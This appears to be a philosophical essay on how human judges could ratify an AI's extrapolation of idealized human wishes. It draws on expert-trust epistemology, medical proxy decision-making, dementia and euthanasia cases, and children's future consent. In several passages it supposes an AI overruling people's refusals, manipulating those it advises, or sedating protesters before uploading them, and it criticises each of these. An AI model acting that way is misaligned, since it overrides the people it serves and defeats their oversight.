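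I would more naturally change my mind after learning what my informed self wants me to want. But something still has to determine what it should wish for me, so Shemmer adds his two constraints. On his final version, something is good for me if my informed self could reasonably want me to want it, assuming I hear of the recommendation. This depends on whether my informed self could justify the desire to me, or to somebody I could trust.

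If the glass contains petrol, the advice not to drink is easy to justify, because somebody can test the liquid and I would rather not die. Advice based on the informed self's experiences usually can't be justified. Suppose I have only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and my informed self has tried vanilla and loves it. Shemmer argues that this cannot justify telling me to want vanilla unless vanilla serves a goal I already have or should have. The informed self might claim that eating a mango gives the same delight I once got from an ice cream, but nobody could check whether the two feelings match. The informed self's tastes may also keep changing as it goes on living, so advice based on them would have no settled content. That leaves advice based on my own goals and on publicly available facts about how to achieve them.

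This is a serious problem for Railton's theory. Shemmer imagines wanting to see the latest Bond film. It is a good action film, but watching it makes him long for something subtler, and he has a terrible time. He would have loved a drama. Most people would say that the drama would have been better for him, but no fact available beforehand could have justified wanting it instead. In a more serious example, a man hates gay people, and his informed self loses that hatred after being stuck on an island with a gay man for two weeks. The informed self thinks the actual man would be much happier without his prejudice, and so do we. But the actual man would conclude that his informed self had gone mad, and Shemmer thinks nobody the man could reasonably trust could convince him otherwise. Railton must therefore give up either his theory or the common view that these changes would be good for the people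 concerned.

A judge can avoid this dilemma by treating the constraint as a rule about when to act on advice, not as a definition of what is good. Losing the hatred can be good for the man even though he has no adequate reason to believe the message. Ratification will then produce more false alarms, because a judge who follows the rule will reject improvements whose value only experience could teach. But the rule gives some protection against an adviser who has merely been converted, or who describes a siren world in which every doubt turns into admiration.

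The judge can also be less strict than Shemmer about appeals to pleasure. Shemmer does not let the adviser recommend an ice cream by appealing to my general desire for pleasure, because pleasure is one of the things the theory is supposed to explain. A judge doesn't have to explain pleasure, and can reasonably try vanilla because a friend with similar tastes recommends it.

### A procedure based on the constraint

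A judge could apply the minimal autonomy constraint as follows.

1. Before hearing any advice, the judge writes down the goals they most want to protect and names several people they trust to check arguments they cannot follow.
2. The adviser gives each reason for the outcome in the form "You want this, and the outcome will achieve it because of these facts."
3. The judge, or somebody on the list, checks those facts without relying on the adviser.
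4. The judge crosses out every reason that depends on a feeling nobody can verify or a value the judge does not yet hold.
5. If the remaining reasons are sufficient, and the outcome does not sacrifice any of the goals written down at the start, the judge accepts the advice. Otherwise, the judge withholds approval, without concluding that the outcome is bad.

Suppose the adviser recommends a treatment that stops ageing. The judge wants to stay healthy, and biologists can test the treatment, so this reason could be accepted. An adviser who recommends compulsory uploading might say, "You want to go on living, and uploading will let you." This is true only if the upload would be conscious and would be the same person, and nobody on the list could check either condition. The fourth step rules out the reason "You will love it once you are there."

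The third step is the hardest to carry out. Shemmer requires only that a trustworthy person who could follow the justification might exist, but a real judge has to find one. At what Yudkowsky calls medium distance, a friend might study for several years and report back. If the adviser were the only teacher, the friend might simply adopt the adviser's views, so it would be better to send several friends to different teachers. At long distance, no human could follow the justification, so under this procedure the judge would always withhold approval.

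### Choosing an expert without being one

Patients usually judge an oncologist's advice by looking for signs that she is competent, rather than by checking her reasons. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe without becoming an expert. He examines five kinds of evidence: the experts' past records, the agreement of other experts, other people's appraisals of them (including formal credentials), their arguments, and their interests and biases.

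Goldman thinks the past record may be the best evidence. A novice can use it because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to assess later. For example, an ordinary person in 2000 could not say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to see whether there is one.

An idealized self has no track record, but the builders could help create one. For example, the AI could make sealed predictions of what the judge will think about twenty unfamiliar questions after studying them for three months with teachers the AI did not choose. If each question has two equally likely answers, the chance of guessing all twenty is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. A perfect score would be strong evidence that the AI can extrapolate the judge's views over three months, but much weaker evidence that it can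 do so over fifty years of growing up. An AI trying to win the judge's trust would also have an incentive to be accurate on questions the judge could check. The judge may never be able to check the answers to some of the most important questions, such as whether uploads feel anything.

Agreement is tempting evidence because CEV acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. Goldman shows when it counts. Let H be the claim that the outcome is good, and let X and Y stand for two advisers endorsing it. Their joint endorsement multiplies the odds of H by

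P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

If Y always repeats what X says, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so Y adds no evidence. Suppose each adviser endorses 80% of good outcomes and 20% of bad ones, and the judge initially gives an outcome a 50% chance of being good. One endorsement raises that probability to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to about 94%. If the second adviser copies the first, the probability stays at 80%, no matter how many more advisers do the same.

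Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement can tell us something, for instance when the follower chose carefully whom to follow. But idealized selves do not choose the procedure that extrapolates them. Since they began as different people, their agreement may show that the advice does not depend on one person's quirks, but they could all share a fault that the procedure introduced. It would be more useful to have separate teams build extrapolations by different methods and compare the results.

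Credentials do not solve the problem. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because the people who award them certify those who have mastered the methods and beliefs the awarders consider fundamental. If the builders certified an extrapolation, the judge would be relying on the builders' view of what a good one looks like.

Goldman distinguishes two ways of learning from arguments. A novice may follow an argument and see that its conclusion is true. If not, the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other cannot, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge. They would be an especially poor sign in an AI, because Hackenburg and colleagues found AIs persuasive when they produced many claims quickly. An adviser speaking alone also has no opponent to answer. The builders could supply an opponent,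 but people in the debate experiments still often chose the false statement.

Goldman illustrates how interests can bias experts with a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. Nobody can pay an idealized self, because it is hypothetical, but the builders and the AI may want approval, and they control what the judge hears from it. An adviser extrapolated through a century of life as an upload may also be attached to that life. The judge can at least ask who chose the conditions under which the adviser became informed, and whether they would have published its advice if it had been to stop.

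### A comprehensible reason for an incomprehensible wish

Yudkowsky accepts that present people may be unable to understand humanity's extrapolated volition, but he holds that handing the world over to it would then require a reason they can understand. This requirement is less demanding than Shemmer's rule, because the judge does not have to understand why the idealized selves want the outcome. The reason can instead be about the adviser or the situation.

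Suppose independent laboratories have confirmed that an incurable disease is about to kill everyone, and uploading is the only escape. A judge who did not know whether uploads are conscious could understand why uploading might be worth the risk. If there were no disease, and the only reason given was that the judge's idealized self wanted everyone uploaded, the judge would still need a reason to believe that the extrapolation had worked.

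## Proxy judgement for adults who cannot assess the outcome

A person in a coma cannot follow even a simple reason for an outcome that would affect them, and neither can most people with advanced dementia or a profound intellectual disability. If ratification is a vote of everyone affected, the builders have to leave these people out or let a *proxy* judge for them. Hospitals face this choice every day, and doctors and courts have developed standards for it.

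The same standards apply to everyone else when an AI acts on what people would want if they knew more, because it is deciding for people who cannot assess the outcome themselves. When those wishes are so far from people's present ones that no explanation would help, every actual person is in the patient's position, and the extrapolation of their wishes serves as the proxy.

### Adults who once could judge and adults who never could

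A woman who develops dementia at 75 leaves decades of evidence about her values. If she was a devout Catholic who believed in the resurrection of the body, her proxy has good grounds for thinking she would have refused compulsory uploading.

A man with a profound intellectual disability from birth has never had a view about anything so abstract. He has likes and dislikes, and people who know him may read them well, noticing, for instance, that music calms him and strangers frighten him. But he has no earlier, competent self whose values a proxy could use to answer a question he cannot grasp.

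American courts have disagreed about whether to imagine such a self. Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had a profound intellectual disability and was dying of leukaemia. In 1977, the highest court in Massachusetts asked what he would choose if he were competent but took into account that he was actually incompetent and would remain so. Most competent patients accepted chemotherapy, which offered a chance of some extra months. Saikewicz would have suffered its effects without understanding why people were hurting him, and the court approved withholding it.

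Four years later, New York's highest court refused to ask this question about John Storar, a 52-year-old with bladder cancer and a similar disability. The court quoted a witness who had compared the question to asking whether, if it snowed all summer, it would then be winter.

The Massachusetts court's question closely resembles Railton's, which is what an informed self would want if he were in the actual person's condition. The court could answer it because the answer depended on pain and fear, which anyone could foresee. The court did not need to know what a competent Saikewicz would have valued, and it could probably have decided the same way by asking what was good for him.

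### Advance directives, substituted judgement and best interests

Courts and doctors usually look first for an *advance directive*, an instruction that the person wrote while still competent. But most people never write one, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* adds that a directive often fails to cover the situation that arises. This problem would be much worse for a directive about the future of humanity, because even someone who could write "Never upload me" couldn't list every strange outcome in advance.

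When no directive fits, the proxy normally turns to *substituted judgement*, deciding as the represented person would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of this standard. The proxy first works out what the patient would have chosen if able to choose in the present circumstances, and then has to accept the moral claim that following that choice is the right thing to do. Someone may dispute the moral claim even when the proxy has guessed the choice correctly.

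If nobody can tell what the person would have chosen, or the person never had relevant values, the proxy decides by *best interests*, meaning what is good for that person. In practice, some proxies use this standard from the start. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Five said they would not use a tool for predicting the patient's preferences, because they had decided by best interests instead.

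These standards can conflict. Suppose uploading would restore the Catholic woman's memory and let her recognise her children again. A proxy using substituted judgement would still refuse, because the woman would have thought the restored person was not her. Under the best interests standard, the proxy should consent if the uploaded mind would be conscious and would be hers. Applying that standard therefore requires knowledge about uploading that every other judge lacks.

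### The UN committee's objection to best interests

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities monitors how states carry out the convention of the same name. Its *General comment No. 1* (2014) rejects the best-interests standard for adults. It distinguishes mental capacity, which is skill in making decisions, from legal capacity, which is the power to hold rights and have others recognise one's decisions. The Committee holds that differences in mental capacity never justify taking away a person's legal capacity.

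That rules out using tests like the MacCAT-T to decide whose choices count. The Committee says that such tests are discriminatory because assessors apply them to disabled people, and that assessors who use them presume to measure the inner workings of a mind. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others must act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of on best interests.

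Much of the case for this position is historical. Guardians and doctors have confined people in institutions, sterilized them and treated them by force, often believing it was for their own good. A best-interests proxy can always answer a plain refusal by saying that the person is wrong about what is good for them. An AI that is very confident in its own view of human welfare could answer everyone's refusals the same way.

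Skowron (2019) complains in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’* that the Committee gave little guidance on what its new standard contains. The psychiatrist George Szmukler pointed out that a person's will, by which he means their deep and fairly stable commitments, can conflict with their preferences, by which he means what they want at the moment. A man who has always wanted to live may refuse food during a psychotic episode because he believes it is poisoned, and doctors instructed to respect both his will and his preferences would not know what to do. In 2015, Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that following the General Comment would harm people with severe mental illness by denying them treatment they need.

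For a patient in a coma, the best interpretation of her will looks much like substituted judgement. An interpreter has very little evidence of Saikewicz's will. He might have pulled out the needle, which would show that he disliked it, but not what he thought about living a few months longer.

Skowron also warns that interpreting people can change them, so the best interpretation of someone may not have been true before it was offered. For example, a relative might tell a hesitant man that he has always loved adventure and would surely enjoy being uploaded. He may come to agree, and nobody could then tell whether he already wanted this or the relative had led him to want it.

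The Committee still holds this position. In 2025 it advised North Korea to abolish guardianship and "all forms of substituted decision-making" (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

### Supported decision-making

The Committee recommends replacing proxies with *supported decision-making*, in which other people help but the disabled person still decides. The person may choose one or more trusted supporters, who might explain the options in simpler language, interpret gestures or help the person plan ahead. The person can refuse support or end it at any time. Others can challenge a supporter who seems to be ignoring the person's wishes. The Committee lists fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation as signs of undue influence.

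This method could include many people in a ratification whom a vote would otherwise exclude. A man with moderate dementia may be unable to follow a forecast of the future but may still be able to tell his daughter that he wants to stay near his garden and his brother. She can then check whether the outcome would allow that. He has answered a small part of *Do I want this now?* himself, so she does not have to guess that part.

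Support cannot help a patient in a coma. It is also of little use when the supporters understand the outcome no better than the person they are helping. The builders could offer an AI as a supporter, but an AI that can explain anything to anyone can also talk people into things in ways they would find hard to notice. The right to challenge a supporter protects people only if somebody can recognise manipulation.

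### How accurate proxies are

Researchers measure a proxy's accuracy with hypothetical cases. They ask a person who is still competent which treatments they would want if, for example, a stroke left them in a coma on a ventilator. They separately ask the proxy to predict the answers, then count how often the predictions match the person's answers.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of this kind ("surrogate" is the usual medical word for a proxy). *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, and 19,526 pairs of answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment to save or sustain life. Proxies were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment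 with them.

Newer work has found broadly similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* tabulates studies of proxy accuracy and finds a median agreement of 71%, with the middle half of the figures between 64% and 75%. Its evidence on whether discussion improves accuracy is more mixed. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs by Sulmasy and colleagues, proxies who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, proxies did better after listening to the patient talk about values with a researcher.

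*I Wish I Knew* is more pessimistic, reporting that discussion seems only to make proxies less likely to say they don't know. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, proxies said that earlier conversations with their partners made them confident of deciding correctly. If talking raises confidence more reliably than accuracy, the builders should not treat a proxy's confidence as a reason to give their vote extra weight.

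Even 68% may overstate how well proxies predict, because two people who both usually say yes will often agree by chance. A later study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows this with four imaginary strokes. In one, patients could choose tPA, a clot-dissolving drug, or no treatment. Proxies predicted the patient's answer correctly in 192 of 200 pairs, or 96%. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a proxy who knew nothing about the patients and always said yes would have been right 97.5% of the time.

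Kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible improvement on chance. Here the proxies also said yes 195 times, so chance agreement was 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. Kappa was (0.960 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or 0.18. In a scenario about joining a clinical trial, where opinions differed more and knowing the individual therefore mattered more, kappa was −0.02, no better than chance.

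Projection is one likely cause. The study of older couples found that people wanted to respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. It suggests that a proxy more willing to take risks than the patient may choose wrongly despite knowing the patient's wishes. Projection can be reasonable, since spouses often share values and one's own opinion is some evidence of the other's. In a vote on an outcome, however, a proxy who projects in effect casts a second vote for their own preference.

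Random mistakes also distort a vote. Suppose that 70% of incapacitated people would approve an outcome, and that proxies are right 68% of the time about both supporters and opponents. The proxies will approve in 0.7 × 0.68 + 0.3 × 0.32 of cases, or about 57%. That is still a majority, but if the rule requires two-thirds, the proxies' vote will fail where the people's own vote would have passed.

### Predicting preferences with statistics and language models

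In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would survey a large sample of the public about imaginary medical cases and record characteristics such as age, sex, education and religion. When a patient lost capacity, a statistical model would estimate what someone with that patient's characteristics would probably want.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the need for a personalized predictor with the case of S, a married woman of 26. A cardiac arrest has left her in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding. Rid and Wendler's predictor might predict that most young women of her background would not want it. Critics object that even an accurate prediction of this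 kind fails to respect her autonomy, because it ignores her own reasons. S may have cared about who decided for her as well as which treatment she got.

Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalised version, called P4. They would take a large language model and train it further (*fine-tune* it) on a smaller body of text by or about S, such as her emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. The model would estimate which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide and how strongly she held each preference. It might predict that S would want to continue tube feeding even if most women like her would not.

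*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a later reply to critics, describes how such a system could help a family even if it understood nothing. It might direct them to an email that a patient called John wrote after seeing a friend's father unable to speak following a stroke, saying he would never want to live like that. The family could check the email and decide how much it mattered. The critics Georg Starke and Ralf Jox had warned that the model might reproduce opinions common in its original training data and miss a patient's unusual ones. Earp and colleagues think better fine-tuning could fix this but accept that only experiments can show whether it does.

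Starke and Jox then helped build a predictor. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing to predict whether each would want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped. One model used demographic details, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did, but the best was right only 70.6% of the time.

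Language models have reached similar scores. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4, a 2023 model, 28 choices by each of 50 simulated cancer patients involving trade-offs between survival, health and cost. GPT-4 then predicted 20 further choices with 70.5% accuracy. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same group simulated 605 kidney patients with more varied preferences. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 75.5% with one earlier choice to 80.0% with five.

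The simulated patients came from statistical models of real people's answers, and real patients may be less orderly. Newer language models might do better than GPT-4. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* page reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype in Singapore, though this is the developers' own figure.

### Why these scores do not carry over to an idealized self

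All of these tests compare a prediction with an answer that somebody gave, or that a model of somebody's answers generated. That answer reflects what an actual person wanted, including any ignorance or confusion behind it, and a predictor that scored 100% would reproduce both. CEV is supposed to correct them, so a successful extrapolation would often differ from the answer and be scored as wrong.

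Developers of a resuscitation predictor describe a milder form of this problem in a post on a BMJ blog. They had to decide whether to predict the instruction in a patient's file, the instruction the patient would have wanted, or the one that patient and doctor would have agreed on after talking it through. The last is closest to what an idealized self would want, but researchers can obtain it only by holding those conversations, whereas the first is already in hospital files.

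Nobody can fully check a prediction of what even an ordinary incapacitated patient would want. Earp and colleagues explain that doctors cannot ask the patient, and if treatment stops and she dies, nobody will ever be able to. If she recovers, she may no longer be the same person, and she may answer differently than she would have before. Preferences also change without incapacitating illness. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

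Researchers avoid this problem by testing predictors on people who are still competent. The sealed predictions suggested earlier would test an extrapolation in the same way, but only over a few months. No competent person can stand in for a version of someone with fifty more years of growing up and far better reasoning. An accuracy of 70% or 87% in predicting actual wishes does not show how accurate an extrapolation is over that distance, or even whether it is better than chance.

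### Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska on dementia

A proxy may know exactly what a person's earlier self wanted when the present self seems to want the opposite. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real Alzheimer's patient whom a medical student had described. She enjoyed peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches, painted the same picture again and again, and turned the pages of mystery novels in no particular order. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks what her doctors should do if, before her illness, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening disease she developed once demented.

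Dworkin thinks they should follow the document, even though Margo is happy. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a whole life good, such as raising children well or keeping one's independence. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole. When she could, she decided that living for years with dementia would spoil it. Dworkin argues that autonomy is the right to shape one's life by one's own values, so respecting hers means letting that earlier decision stand. He also argues that following it is better for her, because her critical interests still count after she has forgotten them.

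The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that Dworkin pays too little attention to Margo as she is now. Many people live from day to day and have no plan for their life as a whole. Those who write directives often know little about dementia and may imagine it as much worse than it is. Unlike competent patients, they also cannot change their minds once they discover that it isn't so bad. Dresser would have doctors give priority to Margo's present interests, and Margo seems to have every interest in staying alive.

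In 1999, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questioned both sides' assumption that people like Margo have lost everything except pleasures and pains. She argued that many patients in the earlier and middle stages of Alzheimer's can still value things. In her account, to value something, a person has to think it is worth wanting and that it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. They do not need to remember their whole life. One patient, Dr B, took part in a psychologist's research and was proud to be doing real science, but he dismissed the day centre's games as "filler". Jaworska thinks others should respect values like his and do the planning he can no longer manage.

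Dworkin's description of Margo does not establish whether she values her painting. If she does, then on Jaworska's view those around her should protect it, even if a document she once signed says otherwise. If she has only passing pleasures, Jaworska's argument gives no reason to overrule the document.

### The Dutch euthanasia case

Dutch courts have had to decide such a conflict. In 2016, a doctor at a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. Four years earlier, she had signed a declaration asking for euthanasia if she had to live in a nursing home. According to DutchNews.nl (2020), she had also written that she wanted to die when she felt "the time was right". By the time she entered the home, she was no longer competent to say whether it was. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee. During the procedure she sat up and seemed to draw back,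 and her son-in-law pushed her down onto the bed.

Prosecutors argued that she might have changed her mind (Associated Press, 2020). In *Reaction on behalf of the Dutch Bishop's Conference* (2020), the Catholic bishops asked whether a paper signed years before could still express her actual will.

The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld the lower court's decision that the doctor had acted with due care and committed no crime. It held that doctors may follow a written request for euthanasia from someone who can no longer express their will, if the request specifically covers advanced dementia. Doctors may interpret the request using other evidence of what the patient intended. The patient must face unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, and doctors have reason to consult two independent doctors instead of the usual one.

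The judges held that a doctor may have to refuse if the patient's later behaviour shows that her actual condition does not match the situation described in her request. They also held that a doctor who expects irrational or unpredictable behaviour during the procedure can give medication beforehand to prevent it. A doctor therefore has to decide whether a patient who pulls away is objecting or merely reacting, and sedating her first removes a chance to find out. Buijsen, a professor of health law, argues that both of the court's rulings in the case are fundamentally flawed.

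The ruling is closer to Dworkin's view than to Dresser's, because it lets a doctor act on an earlier request that the patient can no longer confirm. But Dworkin would go further. Margo was not suffering, so a Dutch doctor could not lawfully have ended her life on the basis of a document alone.

### When the competent self is hypothetical

Dworkin's argument from autonomy loses its basis when an idealized self replaces Margo's earlier self. Margo's document has authority because she lived by the values behind it and signed it herself, whereas an idealized self has never lived or signed anything. An AI that carries out the idealized self's wishes over the actual person's objections is following a directive that somebody else wrote, however closely it resembles one the person would have written.

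His argument from critical interests is stronger. People can be wrong about what would make their lives good, and a better-informed self might correct them. But this gives the idealized self only the authority of an expert adviser, and the actual self needs evidence that that adviser is reliable.

One of Dresser's objections does not apply to idealized selves. A person who signs a directive may not know what dementia is like, but an idealized self is supposed to know exactly what the actual self's life is like. Her main point still applies, since only the actual person can be helped or hurt. An AI that followed her view would not sacrifice contented people to an idealized self's opinion of how they should live.

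Taken alone, though, her standard permits a different disaster. Suppose an AI altered everyone's brain so that they were as happy as Margo and no longer cared about anything beyond their next meal. Their present interests would then be well served. Dworkin can explain what went wrong, because he holds that their earlier concerns, which went beyond pleasant experiences, still count.

Jaworska's view seems to fit extrapolation best when the idealized self is close to the present person. Dr B values research but cannot organise it, so others organise it for him. An AI could similarly supply facts and plans that serve values people already hold. Her argument does not support acting on the wishes of an idealized self who has dropped those values. If Fred, the hunter-gatherer, values hunting and his educated self would not, an AI following Jaworska would help Fred hunt. This would protect him from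 a faulty extrapolation, but the AI would help him hunt even if his educated self were right.

If the AI began uploading people on the ground that their idealized selves had asked for it, and they struggled, it could call the struggling irrational and sedate them, as the doctor did. But it would lack the safeguards she had under the Dutch rules. She had a written request in her patient's own words, without which Dutch law would not have allowed her to begin. Other doctors could assess the patient's suffering, and a committee would review what she had done.

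## Proxy judgement for children

Margo and the woman in the Dutch case had been competent adults, so a proxy could look back at what they had valued. A baby has no such past, but she will probably grow up, and she may one day be able to tell her parents whether they chose well for her. However, their choice helps to form the adult who will judge it. If they have her uploaded at six months, and the upload is conscious, she will grow up with the friends, tastes and beliefs of someone who cannot remember having a body. She may well be glad they did it, though she might have been just as glad if they had refused.

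### What a literal extrapolation of an infant would produce

The infants whose weeping parents confronted the Last Judge come from Yudkowsky's explanation of why his AI would extrapolate the volition of humanity as a whole instead of serving each person's extrapolated volition separately. A six-month-old wants milk, warmth and familiar faces. Yudkowsky thinks the idea that she should become an adult comes from her genes and her parents and isn't in her mind. An AI that served only her volition would consider nothing outside her unless that volition required it. It might add knowledge and speed to her mind and produce a brilliant infant instead of an adult.

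To Yudkowsky, carrying out each infant's own volition looks like taking a philosophy of individual rights much too far, but he isn't certain. People in the thirty-second century, used to far stranger minds, might see nothing wrong with it. He therefore prefers the mistake that people could correct. Extrapolated humanity could later decide to have every infant's own volition carried out, but nobody could undo the builders' choice to begin with an AI that serves each individual separately.

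Yudkowsky also suggests that humanity might define a range of acceptable states of mind and require any mind outside that range to grow into it before choosing anything else. A six-year-old, for example, would have to grow into an 18-year-old before deciding what to become next. Most parents already impose something like this. The requirement protects a child from choices she cannot understand, but whoever sets it also decides what counts as growing up. Yudkowsky lists sending children to school among the modern practices that later people might regard as crimes, so today's adults could get this wrong.

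The requirement also doesn't settle which adult she becomes. When an AI extrapolates a grown man, it starts from an existing character, but for an infant it would have to supply the childhood too. If it modelled the same girl growing up in a strict religious family and in a family of atheist musicians, both of the resulting 18-year-olds would meet the requirement, and they might want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait where humanity's course depends on decisions nobody has made yet. That seems right for a child as well, though waiting can also close options.

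### Why count young children at all

Arbital gives four reasons for including very young children among the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates. Ignoring powerless people who are alive would be nastier than ignoring powerless people who are dead. The children will live in the future that the AI shapes. Their relatives might take offence if the builders left them out. And "everyone now alive" is a simple boundary that people can agree on without arguing over each case.

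These are good reasons for giving children weight, but they do not show that a child has an extrapolated wish for the AI to find. Arbital argues against extrapolating other mammals because the extrapolated animals might have very strange preferences, and because people's extrapolated wishes will protect animals if people ought to protect them. This argument also applies to infants to some extent. Adults' extrapolated wishes would presumably protect babies too, and much more reliably than they would protect animals. The builders could therefore count a baby's welfare in full without claiming to know what an idealized version of her would want.

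### Future-oriented consent

Parents constantly restrict their children without asking what an idealized child would want. In *Paternalism* (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin who wrote about Margo) argues that parents may restrict their children, and sometimes must, because children face serious and permanent dangers and lack some of the abilities needed for fully rational decisions. They find it hard, for instance, to put off a pleasure for long. But he limits this power morally by requiring that the child should eventually come to see that the parents were right. He describes parental restriction as a wager on this later recognition, which he calls "future-oriented consent".

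A father who makes his daughter have a painful vaccination can be fairly confident that she will later approve. He should be much less confident if he forbids her to see her friends because he dislikes their religion, unless he also brings her up to share his dislike.

Some philosophers extended this idea to adults, arguing that they share many of children's failings. On this view, someone who overrules an adult is only doing what that adult would do if fully rational, and is not really opposing the adult's will. Gerald Dworkin rejects this step and sees no gain in disguising the interference. His objection applies to an AI that uploads a protesting adult and tells her that her idealized self agrees, because the AI has overruled her even if it is right about that self.

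Chwang (2009) is one of the few defenders of the idea that later approval can justify an earlier act. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, he begins by separating consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. You may later be very glad that he did it and still demand that he pay for your ruined belongings. On Chwang's account, you consent only if you do not mind what he did, meaning that you give up any claim against him. A grown woman who says she loves her life as an upload has therefore not yet said that her parents were entitled to choose it for her.

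One objection is that a child may die before she can consent, which would make the rightness of her parents' act depend on luck. Chwang replies that consent given beforehand has the same weakness. A surgeon may operate because somebody has forged the patient's signature. If people excuse the surgeon because she reasonably believed she had consent, they should also excuse parents who reasonably expected their child's consent.

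That reply seems fair, but it depends heavily on what the parents expect, and in the upload case the expectation is too easy to satisfy. Parents could be almost certain that their uploaded daughter would one day say she didn't mind, whether or not she could feel anything.

### Parents who produce the approval they expect

Chwang also considers cult members who raise their children to believe the cult's doctrines. The children will probably approve of every restriction their parents placed on them, because their parents taught them the values they judge by. Haley Richmond pointed out in 1998 that this is true of almost any successful upbringing. Parents who insist on honesty and raise their daughter to value it have arranged for her approval as surely as the cult members have.

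When a scientist brainwashes an adult, Chwang can answer that the opinion she held beforehand counts for more. A child brought up in a cult never held another opinion, so he considers how her later approval was caused. It can count if it depends on her own reasoning, but it is worthless if her parents bypassed her ability to reason. He leaves it to others to say exactly where the line falls.

The line is hard to draw in early childhood, because parents form many of a child's values before she can reason about them. A two-year-old learns to share, or to pray, by copying people she loves. It may be more useful to look at what she can do later. Her approval at 25 is some evidence that her parents chose well if she has met people who live differently, has learned to question what her parents told her, and could leave without losing everyone she knows. It is very little evidence if her parents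 made all of this impossible.

### Feinberg's right to an open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg based a right on a similar idea in his 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future*. Some rights, such as the right to choose one's religion, belong only to people who can make their own decisions. Others can violate these rights before a child is able to exercise them. Feinberg gives the example of a two-month-old baby who cannot walk yet. Anyone who cut off his legs would already have violated his right to walk down the street. Feinberg calls such rights "rights-in-trust" because adults must keep them safe until the child can use them.

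Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, distinguishes three views of how open a child's future must be. On the strongest, parents must protect, as far as they can, every option the child might permissibly choose as an adult. On a moderate view, they must protect a reasonable range of options, and on the weakest, they need only let the child develop the capacity to make decisions.

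Millum thinks that Feinberg's reasoning leads to the strongest version, because it gives no reason to protect some options over others. But no parent could satisfy that version. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day isn't spending those hours on gymnastics, and by 18 it will be too late for her to become an Olympic gymnast. The moderate version is more believable, but someone has to decide which options matter, and Feinberg gives no rule for deciding.

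Millum also attacks the example of cutting off a baby's legs. Doing so would injure the baby now, which is wrong whatever he might do later. It would also destroy a capacity, and losing the ability to walk is very different from losing access to some particular walks. He also argues that an adult's right to decide does not extend back to childhood. If you lend me your pen today, it doesn't matter that you would refuse tomorrow. Only an autonomous person's present decision counts, and a baby makes no such decision. Millum's later article, *No right to an open future*, concludes that the justified claims people make in the name of this right rest on the child's interests or on other uncontroversial rights.

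Applying the idea requires much judgement, as *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) shows. In that case, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents, members of a Christian farming community that keeps apart from modern life, to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child’s Right to an Open Future*, finds Feinberg's view of the case puzzling. Feinberg wrote that an education which fits a child for only one way of life permanently closes off the others. Yet he accepted the ruling because he thought two more years of school made only a small difference to the children but might decide whether the community survived.

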